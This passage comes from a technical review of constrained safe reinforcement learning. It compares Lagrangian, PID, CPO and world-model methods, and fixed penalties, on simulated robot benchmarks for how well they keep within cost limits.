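Where the limit is active, the effective weight on cost is λ + ρ(J_C − d). This is the same as adding a proportional term with K_P = ρ, so in the example ρ = 0.45 would stop the oscillation just as well. Stooke and colleagues argue that their method avoids a second-derivative term that the quadratic penalty introduces, but their equations contain the same term because their λ already includes the proportional part. If updates are small and both methods use the same cost estimates, they should behave alike. In practice the estimates often differ. A PID controller uses the measured cost of recent episodes, while an off-policy augmented Lagrangian method may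 use a neural network's prediction.

*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network* applies the idea to a stricter problem, in which expected future cost must stay within a limit from every state. Each state needs its own multiplier λ, but there are too many states to store the multipliers separately, so a neural network takes the state as input and outputs λ. Earlier methods adjusted the network's weights to raise λ in states that broke the limit. But this also changes λ in neighbouring states, some of them safe, so the oscillation can spread.

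The new method calculates a target for each state, max(0, λ + ρF), where F is the predicted future cost, then trains the network to output that target. If λ is 1, ρ is 2 and F is 0.5, the target is 2. ρ grows by 1% whenever violations remain too large, up to a maximum of 5. To keep the agent from becoming too cautious, the experiments allowed a discounted future cost of 0.1 instead of zero. With γ = 0.99, this corresponds to about one unsafe step per thousand if unsafe steps are evenly spread, which is far stricter than the usual limit of 25.

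The researchers tested the method on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds. The base algorithm was soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards some randomness in the agent's actions. The ordinary Lagrangian method and the earlier type of multiplier network both oscillated strongly. PID and an augmented Lagrangian with a single multiplier reduced the oscillation, but often lowered return too. The new method had the best overall combination of return and cost in the last tenth of training. When the researchers kept the quadratic penalty but went back to adjusting the network's weights directly, the oscillation increased, so the targets account for part of the improvement.

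The paper lists no gains for its PID baseline and describes no tuning of any baseline, so PID might have done better with tuning. The paper's convergence proof assumes that return is a concave function of the policy and cost a convex one, which is generally untrue when an action changes the states that follow. As with ADRC, nobody appears to have replicated the results.

Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, found no consistent improvement when they added a quadratic penalty to SAC with a single multiplier. They attribute this to SAC's policy, which draws actions from a single bell curve and cannot represent several separate good actions, such as passing a hazard on the left or on the right. Inaccurate cost estimates early in training make the problem worse by steering the bell curve towards poor actions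 and distorting the updates of λ.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the Gaussian policy with a diffusion policy, which starts from random noise and refines it into an action over several steps. With an ordinary Lagrangian, λ still oscillated and the agent kept breaking the limit. With the quadratic penalty, both λ and the violations settled much sooner. A more flexible policy therefore did not stop the oscillation without damping. They did not include a PID baseline, so it is unclear whether a proportional term would have stabilised the diffusion policy equally well.

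## How does constrained policy optimization try to keep every update under the limit?

Lagrangian methods, including the PID version, adjust λ after measuring a policy's cost, whereas constrained policy optimization (CPO) predicts the next policy's cost before adopting it. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those that are close to the current policy and have a predicted cost within the limit. Achiam and colleagues built it on TRPO, which caps how far the policy can move in one step.

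### The prediction

If π_k is the current policy, CPO chooses the next policy π to maximise the average reward advantage, subject to two constraints:

J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d, and average KL divergence between π and π_k ≤ δ.

A_C(s, a) is the cost advantage, the extra cost that action a leads to in state s. E averages it over the states that the current policy visits and the actions that the new policy would pick in them. Dividing by 1 − γ turns this average per step into a discounted total. Suppose γ is 0.99, the current cost is 20 and the limit is 25. If a new policy's actions add 0.03 per step, its predicted cost is 23 and CPO permits it. If they add 0.06, the predicted cost rises to 26, so CPO rules the policy out.

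The prediction would be exact if it averaged over the states that the new policy visits, but CPO has no data from the new policy yet. A robot that learns to drive slightly faster may reach a crowded part of the floor more often, and the prediction gives that part too little weight. The cap on KL divergence keeps this error small, so the cap matters for safety as well as stable learning.

### One update, step by step

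Solving this problem exactly is too expensive for a network with thousands of weights. CPO therefore works with simpler approximations:

1. It runs the current policy for a batch of episodes. From these it estimates the excess cost, c = J_C − d, and the gradients of return (g) and cost (b) with respect to the weights.
2. It treats return and cost as linear in the change of weights, x, and KL divergence as quadratic. The problem becomes: maximise g·x subject to c + b·x ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ. The matrix H measures how strongly the weights affect the action probabilities.
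3. It solves this problem. The answer has the form x = H⁻¹(g − λb)/μ, where λ is the weight on cost and μ sets the length of the step.
4. If no permitted step brings predicted cost within the limit, it ignores reward and takes the largest permitted step that lowers cost. This is the recovery step.
5. It recalculates the predictions from the batch without the linear and quadratic shortcuts. If the step fails this check, CPO shortens it and tries again, a procedure known as a backtracking line search.

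In an invented example, a policy has two weights, one for speed and one for steering, and each update has a maximum step length of 1. Raising the speed weight by 1 adds 4 to return and 10 to cost, while raising the steering weight by 1 adds 3 to return and doesn't change cost.

| Current cost | Step (speed, steering) | λ | Predicted change in return | Predicted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 below the limit | 0.8, 0.6 | 0 | +5 | 2 below |
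| 5 below | 0.5, 0.87 | 0.23 | +4.6 | at the limit |
| At the limit | 0, 1 | 0.40 | +3 | at the limit |
| 5 above | −0.5, 0.87 | 0.57 | +0.6 | at the limit |
| 12 above | −1, 0 | recovery step | −4 | 2 above |

CPO calculates λ from scratch at every update, using the current excess and the current gradients. It keeps no running total between updates, so after a bad start it has no accumulated λ to bring back down. In the earlier frictionless example, a Lagrangian method took seven iterations to raise λ to 2, the value that holds cost steady. With accurate predictions, CPO would use this value as soon as cost reached the limit.

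The designer also doesn't have to choose a step size or gains for λ. If every reward is ten times larger, λ becomes ten times larger in the same update and the policy step does not change. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian but more complex to implement.

### The worst-case bound

Achiam and colleagues prove that if an update solves the original problem exactly, the cost of the new policy is at most

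d + √(2δ)γε/(1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any single state. The added term covers the error from using the old policy's states instead of the new policy's. If the KL divergence is δ, the two policies' action probabilities differ by at most √(δ/2) on average, measured by total variation distance, which runs from 0 to 1. Different actions lead to different states, and the proof shows that the shares of time spent in each state change by a total of at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times that average difference. Each unit of this change adds at most ε to the error per step, and dividing by 1 − γ again gives the discounted total.

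With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the added term is about 1,400ε. If cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted cost of any policy is at most 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε exceeds about 0.07. With a discounted limit of 25, that threshold falls to about 0.05. An ε of 0.5 means that in some state, the new policy's actions lead to half an unsafe step more or less than the old policy's. With the same limit of 25, the bound is then about 725, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. The 2017 experiments used γ = 0.995, which makes the added term about 5,600ε and the largest possible discounted cost 200.

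A smaller δ tightens the bound only slowly. With ε fixed at 0.5, reducing the added term to 1 would take a δ about 500,000 times smaller. The real requirement is probably less extreme, because ε is zero when the policy doesn't change and so would usually shrink too. Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that adds to the predicted cost a safety margin that grows with the KL divergence. In theory, this update keeps every policy within the limit if the first one is. They did not use it because its steps might be very small when γ is close to 1.

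The paper claims in some places that CPO guarantees policies will satisfy the constraints throughout training, and in others that they will nearly satisfy them. The bound supports only the weaker claim, and only barely at ordinary settings. *ProSh* (2025) objects that such methods offer no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training. The evidence that CPO keeps policies within the limit therefore comes from experiments.

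### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two tasks, Circle and Gather. Circle, the task from their fixed-penalty test, had a circle of radius 10 or 15 units and a safe strip only 5 or 6 units wide. In Gather, the robot earned a reward of 10 for each apple it collected and incurred a cost of 1 for each bomb.

| Robot and task | Cost limit | Steps per episode | Full episodes per batch | Seeds |
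|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Circle | 5 | 50–65 | about 770–1,000 | 5 |
| Ant, Circle | 10 | 500 | 200 | 10 |
| Humanoid, Circle | 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 10 |
| Point, Gather | 0.1 | 15 | about 3,300 | 5 |
| Ant, Gather | 0.2 | 500 | 200 | 10 |

CPO approximately enforced the limit on all five tasks, and with the Point robot it kept cost almost exactly at the limit. A Lagrangian method with the same kind of capped policy update usually ended within the limit but did not stay within it throughout training. On Ant-Circle, its cost was close to the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and cost rose sharply. Starting λ at 1,000 kept the Lagrangian method within the limit on the Point tasks but substantially reduced return.

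These results favour CPO, but Achiam and colleagues did little tuning of the Lagrangian method. They tried only two step sizes for λ, 0.001 and 0.01, and reported results for 0.01, which performed better. The step size mattered a great deal in later experiments by Stooke and colleagues.

CPO also used cost shaping on every task except Point-Gather. A second network learned to predict the probability that the robot would enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. The algorithm added this probability to the cost, with a weight of 1 on the Circle tasks and 0.01 on Ant-Gather. The Lagrangian method used the same shaped cost. Since the shaped cost is never below the true cost, keeping it at the limit leaves a margin. The added cost also penalizes the agent for approaching an unsafe state, before it enters one. In tests on Ant-Circle and Ant-Gather, CPO kept the true cost close to the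 limit even without shaping, and shaping removed almost all of the remaining excess.

### Why CPO still breaks the limit

CPO did much worse on Safety Gym, where it broke the limit in nearly every environment. *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Achiam, 2021), a thesis that covers both sets of experiments, reports that CPO correctly kept the predicted cost within the limit there. It therefore attributes the violations to errors in the prediction. The line search cannot catch these errors because it checks each step against the same batch that produced the prediction. The Safety Gym experiments also left out cost shaping, so CPO had no safety margin for these errors.

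Sampling noise is one source of error. If the cost of single episodes has a standard deviation of 40, the average over a Safety Gym batch of thirty episodes is typically off by about 7, and the average over a Point-Gather batch of 3,300 episodes by about 0.7. CPO leaves no margin for this error. Once the limit binds, it aims exactly at the limit, so about half of its policies would violate the constraint even if high and low errors were equally likely.

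Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, attribute CPO's oscillation and overshoot to noisy cost advantages and to the constraint having no effect until the policy is close to the limit. In the two-weight example, CPO takes the same step at 10 units below the limit as it would with no limit. Their method, C-TRPO, changes the measure of distance between policies so that a new policy counts as further away the more of the remaining allowance it would use, and as infinitely far away if its predicted cost exceeds the limit. After a violation, C-TRPO lowers cost to 80% of the limit before it pursues reward again.

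On eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with five seeds each, C-TRPO had a lower summed excess than CPO and competitive returns. Its final policies were within the limit on average, while CPO's were not. Removing one component at a time indicated that the new distance and the 80% rule both helped. C-TRPO reduces the damage from noisy cost estimates, but it still depends on their accuracy.

CPO's cost estimates can also be consistently too low. They come from a cost critic, a network that predicts future cost from each state. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, compared these predictions with the average cost of 1,000 real episodes and found that the critic consistently underestimated cost during training, with both CPO and PID-Lagrangian. They attribute this to a selection effect. Suppose two actions both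 lead to a cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. An agent that picks the action with the lower estimate will expect a cost of 9 on average but incur 10.

MICE adds an extra cost in states that resemble unsafe states from recent experience, and adjusts that cost according to the critic's past errors. This brought the bias in the critic's cost estimates close to zero, and MICE broke the limit less than PID-Lagrangian on a set of navigation and velocity tasks. Adding a constant to all the cost estimates worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The benefit therefore seems to come from raising the estimates for the right states rather than raising all of them.

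Overestimating the size of the cost gradient can also cause violations. In the 2017 experiments, it led CPO to take unsafe steps with the Ant and Humanoid robots. An overestimate can make too small a correction look sufficient. If cost is 5 above the limit and speed really affects cost half as much as estimated, the step in the table lowers cost by only 2.5. Achiam and colleagues fixed the problem by making the cost advantages depend less on costs observed much later in the episode.

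CPO's approximations add further errors. Its linear estimate of cost misses any curvature, and it also approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b because H is too large to invert directly. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) avoids both approximations with FOCOPS, which first finds the best new action probabilities without considering the network's weights, then trains the network to match them. However, FOCOPS sets the weight on cost with the ordinary Lagrangian update, so it again depends on an accumulated multiplier.

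FOCOPS got higher returns than CPO on six tasks with a speed limit, but it was no better at staying under the limit. After training, CPO's average cost was below the limit on all six tasks, while FOCOPS's was slightly above it on two (152.4 against a limit of 152.0, and 25.3 against 24.5). Removing these approximations seems to have improved return more than safety. CPO's compliance on these six tasks also suggests that its failures on Safety Gym depend partly on the tasks.

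Finally, the bound assumes that some policy within reach has a predicted cost under the limit. An untrained agent's cost may be far above the limit. If its cost is 200, the limit is 25 and each recovery step lowers cost by 10, CPO needs 18 updates to become feasible, and any progress on the task during those updates is accidental. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the recovery step. PCPO takes an ordinary TRPO step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit, however far away that is. A long move makes the linear estimate less reliable, and PCPO's worst-case bound grows with the initial excess over the limit.

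Yang and colleagues report that PCPO had 3.5 times fewer violations and earned about 15% more reward than earlier methods, averaged over four tasks. These figures cover whole training runs, so they do not separately measure how well PCPO recovers from a bad start. Zhang and colleagues also note that PCPO did not consistently outperform CPO in those experiments.

The recovery step may also explain what happens when the limit is deliberately impossible to meet. *AutoCost* (2023) gave CPO a limit of −0.1, although costs cannot be negative, and violations fell almost to zero. With a limit of −1, violations disappeared, but performance dropped sharply. When no policy can meet the limit, CPO spends most or all of its updates lowering cost and has little opportunity to learn the task.

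## Which methods violated least during training on Safety Gym and its successors?

In the main benchmark studies, Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO usually incurred less cost than CPO but tended to earn less return. The gap depends heavily on the software and settings. In several recent experiments, Lagrangian methods exceeded the cost limit for much of training.

### The 2019 Safety Gym study

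Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms on all 18 Safety Gym environments that have costs, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds per environment. The Point and Car robots trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million. PPO and TRPO did not take cost into account, while CPO and the Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO were designed to keep cost within the limit.

Returns and costs differ greatly between environments, so Ray and colleagues divided each result by PPO's result in the same environment before averaging. A return of 0.5 is half of PPO's. Final violation is the amount by which a method's cost exceeds the limit at the end of training, divided by PPO's excess. If the limit is 25 and PPO ends at a cost of 125, a method that ends at 35 scores 0.1. The last column is the cost rate over all of training, relative to PPO's.

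| Method | Return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Both Lagrangian methods finished close to the limit. CPO exceeded it by 59% as much as PPO did, and its cost rate was about two and a half times that of the Lagrangian methods, although it earned more than twice their return.

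These cost rates rank the methods, but they don't show whether a run met the limit on average. A cost rate of 0.245 means an average episodic cost of about 12 where PPO averages 50 over training, but about 49 where PPO averages 200.

The averages also include Doggo, on which PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.054. A robot that has not learned to walk anywhere useful rarely reaches the hazards, so it can easily stay within the limit. CPO earned 0.552 on Doggo, but its final violation was 1.065, slightly more than that of PPO, which ignores cost. TRPO, on which CPO is built, had a higher violation of 1.513. Leaving Doggo out does not change the ranking. Over the twelve Point and Car environments, both Lagrangian methods have a cost rate of about 0.26 and CPO has 0.53. Returns are 0.36 for PPO-Lagrangian, 0.47 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 0.90 for CPO.

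This contradicted the 2017 experiments, in which CPO kept cost near the limit during training while a Lagrangian method let it rise well above the limit. Ray and colleagues inferred that Safety Gym was harder than the earlier tasks. They had also left out the cost shaping used in 2017. The new results only partly answer the 2017 criticism that Lagrangian methods let cost rise temporarily, because a low cost rate can hide such rises.

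The study did not include an agent with a fixed penalty, so it compares ways of enforcing a limit but does not test Ray and colleagues' own argument that limits work better than penalties. Later experiments only partly fill this gap. *OSIL* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive penalty coefficients on a Circle task with the Point robot, and the adaptive version consistently learned policies with lower cost. But its agent learns from recorded behaviour instead of exploring, so the experiment provides no evidence about violations during exploration.

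### Safety-Gymnasium by robot and task

Ji and colleagues compared eight constrained algorithms on 20 navigation tasks, combining five robots with the Goal, Button, Push and Circle tasks at level 1. They also tested them on six velocity tasks. Their tables cover finished policies, while a separate chart shows how cost varied during training. These are the results for five of the methods on the navigation tasks, with a limit of 25 and equal weight for each task:

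| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average return (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 21 | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 31 | 0.64 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 9 of 20 | 30 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 33 | 0.67 |
| PCPO | 9 of 20 | 29 | 0.40 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian, which share a base algorithm, are almost level here. PPO-Lagrangian complied more often than either, but at about half the return.

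Results varied greatly between robots. With Car, PPO-Lagrangian was within the limit on all four tasks and CPO on none. CPO had done worst with Doggo in 2019, but this time it was within the limit on three of that robot's four tasks. On Doggo's Goal task, CPO earned 0.30 at a cost of about 12, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.18 at a cost of 17, and PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.05 at a cost of 0.

The Button tasks were the hardest. No constrained method earned more than 27% of PPO's return on any of them, and with Racecar all eight methods exceeded the cost limit while earning almost no return. Low cost was sometimes a sign of failure. With Racecar in the Push task, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 0 and a return of −0.40.

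PPO's return is also not an upper bound. On the Push task with the Point robot, CPO's return was 2.22 times PPO's, at a cost of about 20, which is within the limit. PPO had evidently not found the best policy there, so dividing by its return makes the constrained methods look better than they are.

The methods kept to the cost limit much better on the velocity tasks, where layouts do not change. CPO, PCPO and PID-Lagrangian met the limit on all six, PPO-Lagrangian on five and TRPO-Lagrangian on four. TRPO-Lagrangian's worst result was a cost of about 60 with Humanoid.

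Ji and colleagues also ran the same algorithms from different software libraries. The averages below cover the Goal and Button tasks with Point and Car:

| Software | CPO: cost, return | TRPO-Lagrangian: cost, return |
|---|---|---|
| Code from the 2019 study | 70, 0.70 | 23, 0.40 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 62, 0.18 | 20, 0.26 |
| SafePO | 38, 0.44 | 27, 0.44 |

TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than CPO on these tasks in all three libraries, as it did in the 2019 study. However, CPO's cost was three times TRPO-Lagrangian's with the 2019 code and only 40% higher with SafePO. Much of the gap in the 2019 study may therefore come from its implementation and tuning of CPO.

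The ranking also changes when methods are judged by how far cost strays from the limit during training. Ji and colleagues sorted training results by their distance from the limit, and PPO-Lagrangian was both far above it and far below it more often than CPO. PID control reduced the time that the Lagrangian method spent far above the limit. Based on these results, a designer who wants a low total cost might choose PPO-Lagrangian, while one who wants to avoid large violations might prefer CPO or PID control.

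### A limit of zero

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) report the clearest figures for cumulative cost in *GUARD*, a benchmark whose robots include a drone, robotic arms and several walking machines. They built every method on TRPO with the same network size, set the cost limit at zero, and tuned method-specific settings by hand. They used two seeds and trained most robots for 6 million steps, but Ant and Walker for 30 million.

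These are some of the results for the Goal task with eight hazards. The first figure is the final return and the second is the average cost per 1,000 steps over the whole of training:

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 26.2, 6.7 | 25.5, 3.4 | 25.9, 3.6 |
| Ant | 59.4, 9.7 | 35.0, 5.6 | 60.2, 9.2 |
| Humanoid | 11.7, 7.9 | 6.1, 6.6 | 12.0, 7.4 |
| Three-joint arm | 19.9, 29.3 | 6.1, 5.7 | 16.3, 21.0 |

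With the Point robot, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian performed nearly equally, and both halved the cost with almost no loss of return. With the Ant robot, CPO behaved almost like unconstrained TRPO. Over 30 million steps, it accumulated about 276,000 units of cost, compared with 291,000 for TRPO and 168,000 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

The pattern extends beyond these four robots. Zhao and colleagues tested nine robots on three tasks: Goal with fixed hazards, Goal with "ghosts" (hazards that slowly chase the robot), and Push with fixed hazards. TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost rate than CPO in 22 of the 27 combinations of robot and task, the same rate in four, and a higher rate in one.

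A cost limit of zero probably exaggerates the difference, because λ can then rise but never fall. The Lagrangian agent therefore becomes more and more cautious, even if this ruins its return. In the Push task with the three-joint arm, TRPO-Lagrangian ended with a return of −195, while CPO's was about zero. CPO has no accumulated λ, and it still pursues reward whenever it predicts that a single step can bring cost within the limit. Unconstrained cost is only about 8 per episode with Ant, so an overestimated cost gradient could make a small correction look sufficient.

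Zhao and colleagues also tested a "safety layer", which replaces each action with the nearest one that a learned linear model predicts to be safe. With the drone in the Goal task, it had less than half the cost rate of either TRPO-Lagrangian or CPO. But with Ant, its cost rate was nearly four times that of unconstrained TRPO, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to Ant's movements being too complex for a linear model to capture. None of the methods reliably reduced cost to zero.

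### Newer comparisons, and how much any of them can prove

Recent training curves are less favourable to Lagrangian methods. *SteinGate* (2026) presents a method designed to be sensitive to unusually costly outcomes. In its Safety-Gymnasium experiments, the Lagrangian baselines stayed above the cost limit for long stretches of training. In a separate comparison on four tasks, CPO's cost was close to or above the limit, while the new method had lower cost and competitive returns. The 2026 experiments with ADRC controllers had similar results for ordinary PPO-Lagrangian.

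Both papers propose a new method and use the Lagrangian methods as baselines, so their authors had less reason to tune those baselines well. Ray and colleagues had different incentives in 2019. They were not promoting a new algorithm, and one of them had co-invented CPO, which did badly. But they too tuned by hand, and they warned against taking their results as the best each type of algorithm can do.

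Few studies use enough seeds to settle close comparisons. If three runs of one method end with costs of 15, 25 and 35, the mean of 25 is exactly at the limit, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 50. *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises published comparisons for reporting average scores without this uncertainty. It also proposes separate measures for training and testing, because each reveals problems that the other does not.

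Averaged curves can also hide violations. If one run alternates between costs of 5 and 45 and a second does the opposite, their average stays at 25, although one of them is always far above the limit. Smoothing a single run over time has the same effect. A curve near the limit is therefore weak evidence of steady training unless the individual runs are also shown.

Most of these studies also use a single limit, which can be lenient on one task and strict on another. In Safety-Gymnasium, meeting a limit of 25 requires cutting unconstrained PPO's cost by about half on the level 1 Goal task with Point, but by 94% on the Button task with Car. A ranking of methods averaged over both tasks may therefore not apply to either.

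Larger experiments will not necessarily show which methods violate least during training. *CRAX* (2026) trains each method for 500 million steps, fifty times as many as the 2019 runs with Point and Car. But it classifies a policy as safe or unsafe by its average cost over 128 episodes after training, which excludes the cost incurred during training.

### Why agents have to incur cost to learn

An agent that starts with no knowledge of its surroundings can't avoid incurring some cost. Its sensors may detect a hazard ahead, but it has no basis for treating the hazard differently from empty floor until it has entered one and received a cost.

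Algorithms such as PPO, TRPO and CPO learn from each new batch and then discard it, so, as Ray and colleagues point out, the agent must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them. If an accident happens once in 100,000 steps on average, about 74% of batches of 30,000 steps contain no example of it. Without new examples, the cost critic retains some of what it learned from earlier batches but can't correct its predictions about the accident. The agent still keeps learning about reward and may drift back towards the hazard. Storing old experience helps because the agent can learn from the same accident many times.

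An agent with enough prior knowledge can avoid unsafe acts altogether. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (Wachi, Wei and Sui, 2021) presents a method that predicts the safety of nearby places from sensor readings and calculates a margin of error for each prediction. The agent moves to a place only if it is safe even at the pessimistic end of that margin and has a safe way back. In a Safety Gym task with one goal and several hazards, the agent committed no unsafe acts in 200 runs. CPO and the two Lagrangian methods all committed unsafe acts while learning and earned comparable reward.

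That result depends on strong assumptions. The agent knew in advance where each move would take it and started in an area known to be safe. Wachi and colleagues gave every method 40 samples of reward and safety beforehand, but only theirs was designed to turn such samples into a safety guarantee. They also divided the floor into a 50-by-50 grid for their own method, and they acknowledge that the method is still far from practical for robots with continuous movements. They note that without prior information about which states are safe, no agent can guarantee safety even at its first step.

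### Learning from imagined accidents

A less demanding approach is to let the agent learn its own simulator, or world model, from stored experience. The agent can then have most of its accidents in imagination. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, train a world model to predict future observations, rewards and costs. In one version of the method, the agent plans before every action:

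1. It imagines about 500 possible sequences of 15 actions and predicts the return and cost of each.
2. If enough sequences have a predicted cost below the limit, it keeps the safe ones with the highest predicted return. Otherwise it keeps those with the lowest cost.
3. It generates new sequences similar to the ones it kept, and repeats the process six times.
4. It carries out the first action of a sequence drawn from the final set, observes the result and plans again.

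Another version trains an ordinary policy on imagined episodes with a Lagrangian method, which makes decisions faster once training is over.

Huang and colleagues tested their method on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which the agent sees only camera images, with five runs per experiment. After 2 million steps, the version with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, with 94.3% lower cost. Final costs were close to zero.

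The limit in these camera tasks was 2 instead of the usual 25. Huang and colleagues did not set it at zero because small errors in the world model can give a perfectly safe plan a predicted cost slightly above zero, which would leave the planner with no acceptable option. A run of 2 million steps that stays at this limit accumulates 4,000 units of cost, compared with 250,000 for a run of 10 million steps at a limit of 25. The lower total comes from both the stricter limit and faster learning.

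World models reduce violations during training but do not eliminate them. SafeDreamer collects its first data with a random policy, which does nothing to avoid hazards. Huang and colleagues describe its behaviour as safe from the beginning of training on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but on a harder racing task it took about 1.5 million steps to get cost close to zero. The method also depends on how well the world model represents hazards. When they stopped training the model to reconstruct the camera images, cost did not fall. Shmueli and Shperberg found that learned simulators often predict too little cost, which is a reason to expect similar failures elsewhere.

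Huang and colleagues also compared SafeDreamer with PPO in the driving simulator MetaDrive. PPO was trained on a shaped reward, presumably with a penalty for collisions and leaving the road. After training, SafeDreamer reached its destination in every test at an average cost of 2.2, while PPO arrived 72% of the time at a cost of 14.1. But the two agents differed in how they learned as well as in how they treated cost, so we can't tell from this result how much of PPO's disadvantage came from using a penalty.

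## Does a tuned fixed penalty do as well as an adaptive multiplier?

A tuned fixed penalty can trade off return and cost about as well as an adaptive multiplier, but the resulting cost tends to be further from the chosen limit, and tuning the penalty takes many more training runs. The best evidence is a study that Spoor and colleagues published in October 2025 and revised heavily in March 2026.

### Twenty-five penalties on eight tasks

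The revised study covers eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Four are navigation tasks with the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push) and four are velocity tasks (Hopper, Walker, HalfCheetah and Ant). On each task, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO with 25 fixed values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They ran ten seeds for each value, each for 35 million steps. To estimate λ*, the best fixed value for the cost limit, they plotted average cost against λ, smoothed the curve and read off the λ at which it crossed the limit.

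They compared λ* with the ordinary Lagrangian update and PID control, using two limits per task (10 and 25 for navigation, 25 and 400 for velocity). The total was 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs.

At a limit of 25, λ* ranged from 0.73 on Push to 4.33 on Button. Tightening the limit to 10 raised λ* from 0.80 to 1.07 on Circle, from 2.31 to 4.67 on Goal, and from 0.73 to 2.24 on Push. The experiments used the gradient rescaling described earlier, under which λ should settle near 1 whenever the limit binds, so these differences are larger than expected. The velocity tasks came fairly close to 1 at a limit of 25, with values between 1.11 and 1.70. The high values on Button and Goal may be due to noise. Rescaling gives the measured cost gradient the same length as the reward gradient, so if more of the cost gradient is noise, it needs a larger λ to have the same effect.

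### What the slope of the frontier means

The fixed-λ runs also show how much return the agent gives up at each cost limit. Spoor and colleagues plotted average return against average cost for each λ to trace the frontier between the two. The steeper the frontier is at a given limit, the more return the agent would gain if the limit were slightly looser.

On Circle, the frontier is steep below a cost of about 20 and fairly flat above it. On Button, the slope is much the same throughout. A limit of 25 is therefore just past the restrictive region on Circle but well inside it on Button. The slope doesn't measure how hard a task is to learn, and it depends on the units of return. The Velocity frontiers look steeper partly because returns on those tasks run into the thousands.

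Hopper's frontier is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter from there to 300, and then steep again. The best achievable policies could not produce this shape, because a mixture of a cautious policy and a fast one would get more reward at the same cost than the policies in the flatter middle section. The measured frontier therefore shows the trade-offs that PPO found, which are not always the best possible.

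Spoor and colleagues recommend testing at several limits, including 15 and 40 for Goal and 5, 200 and 400 for Hopper, because a method can do well in a steep region and badly in a flat one.

### Results at two limits

These are some of the average costs over the last 5% of training:

| Task | Limit | λ* | Fixed at λ* | Ordinary Lagrangian | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 10 | 4.67 | 8.49 | 9.06 | 27.47 |
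| Hopper | 25 | 1.11 | 6.3 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| Ant | 25 | 1.28 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 18.6 |
| Ant | 400 | 0.61 | 506 | 323 | 377 |
| HalfCheetah | 400 | 0.79 | 284 | 315 | 387 |

Spoor and colleagues call a method best in a setting if it has the highest return among the methods whose average cost is within the limit. No method was best in every setting. On the velocity tasks, the ordinary update was best in four of the eight settings, PID in three and the fixed penalty in one. On Goal with a limit of 25, all three exceeded the limit, so none qualified as best.

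That count understates how well the fixed penalty performed, because the fixed penalty often missed the limit but still earned a good return for its cost. On Walker at a limit of 400, it earned 4,334 at a cost of 410, compared with 4,089 at a cost of 418 for PID. Both exceeded the limit, so the ordinary update won with a return of 3,400.

The fixed penalty's main weakness was that it missed the cost limit by more than the adaptive multipliers did. At a limit of 25, its average cost on the velocity tasks was typically 21 units from the limit, compared with 2 for the ordinary update and 5 for PID. It was always too cautious, keeping costs below the limit, including on Circle, where it ended at a cost of 4.75. At a limit of 400, the average distances were 65 for the fixed penalty, 55 for the ordinary update and 27 for PID.

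At a limit of 25, the fixed penalty produced cautious policies that received less reward on some tasks. On Hopper, its return was 1,292, compared with 1,683 for the ordinary update. On Ant, its average return was −2,602, while both adaptive methods exceeded 3,300. The standard deviation between Ant seeds was 6,697, so some runs must have failed badly.

Many of the differences are uncertain even with ten seeds. The fixed penalty's only win on a velocity task was on HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 400, where its mean cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. The standard error of that mean is about 135, so another ten seeds could easily have averaged more than 400.

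### How fair was the comparison?

The search for λ* took 250 runs per task, whereas each adaptive method needed ten runs per limit. At about 23 processor-core hours per run, the search took about 5,750 hours per task and each adaptive method about 230 per limit. A designer could save time by trying each λ with a single seed, but costs varied so much between seeds that the result would be unreliable. However, one search covers every limit, while an adaptive method must be retrained for each new one. The adaptive methods might also need their own search, since Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting for each.

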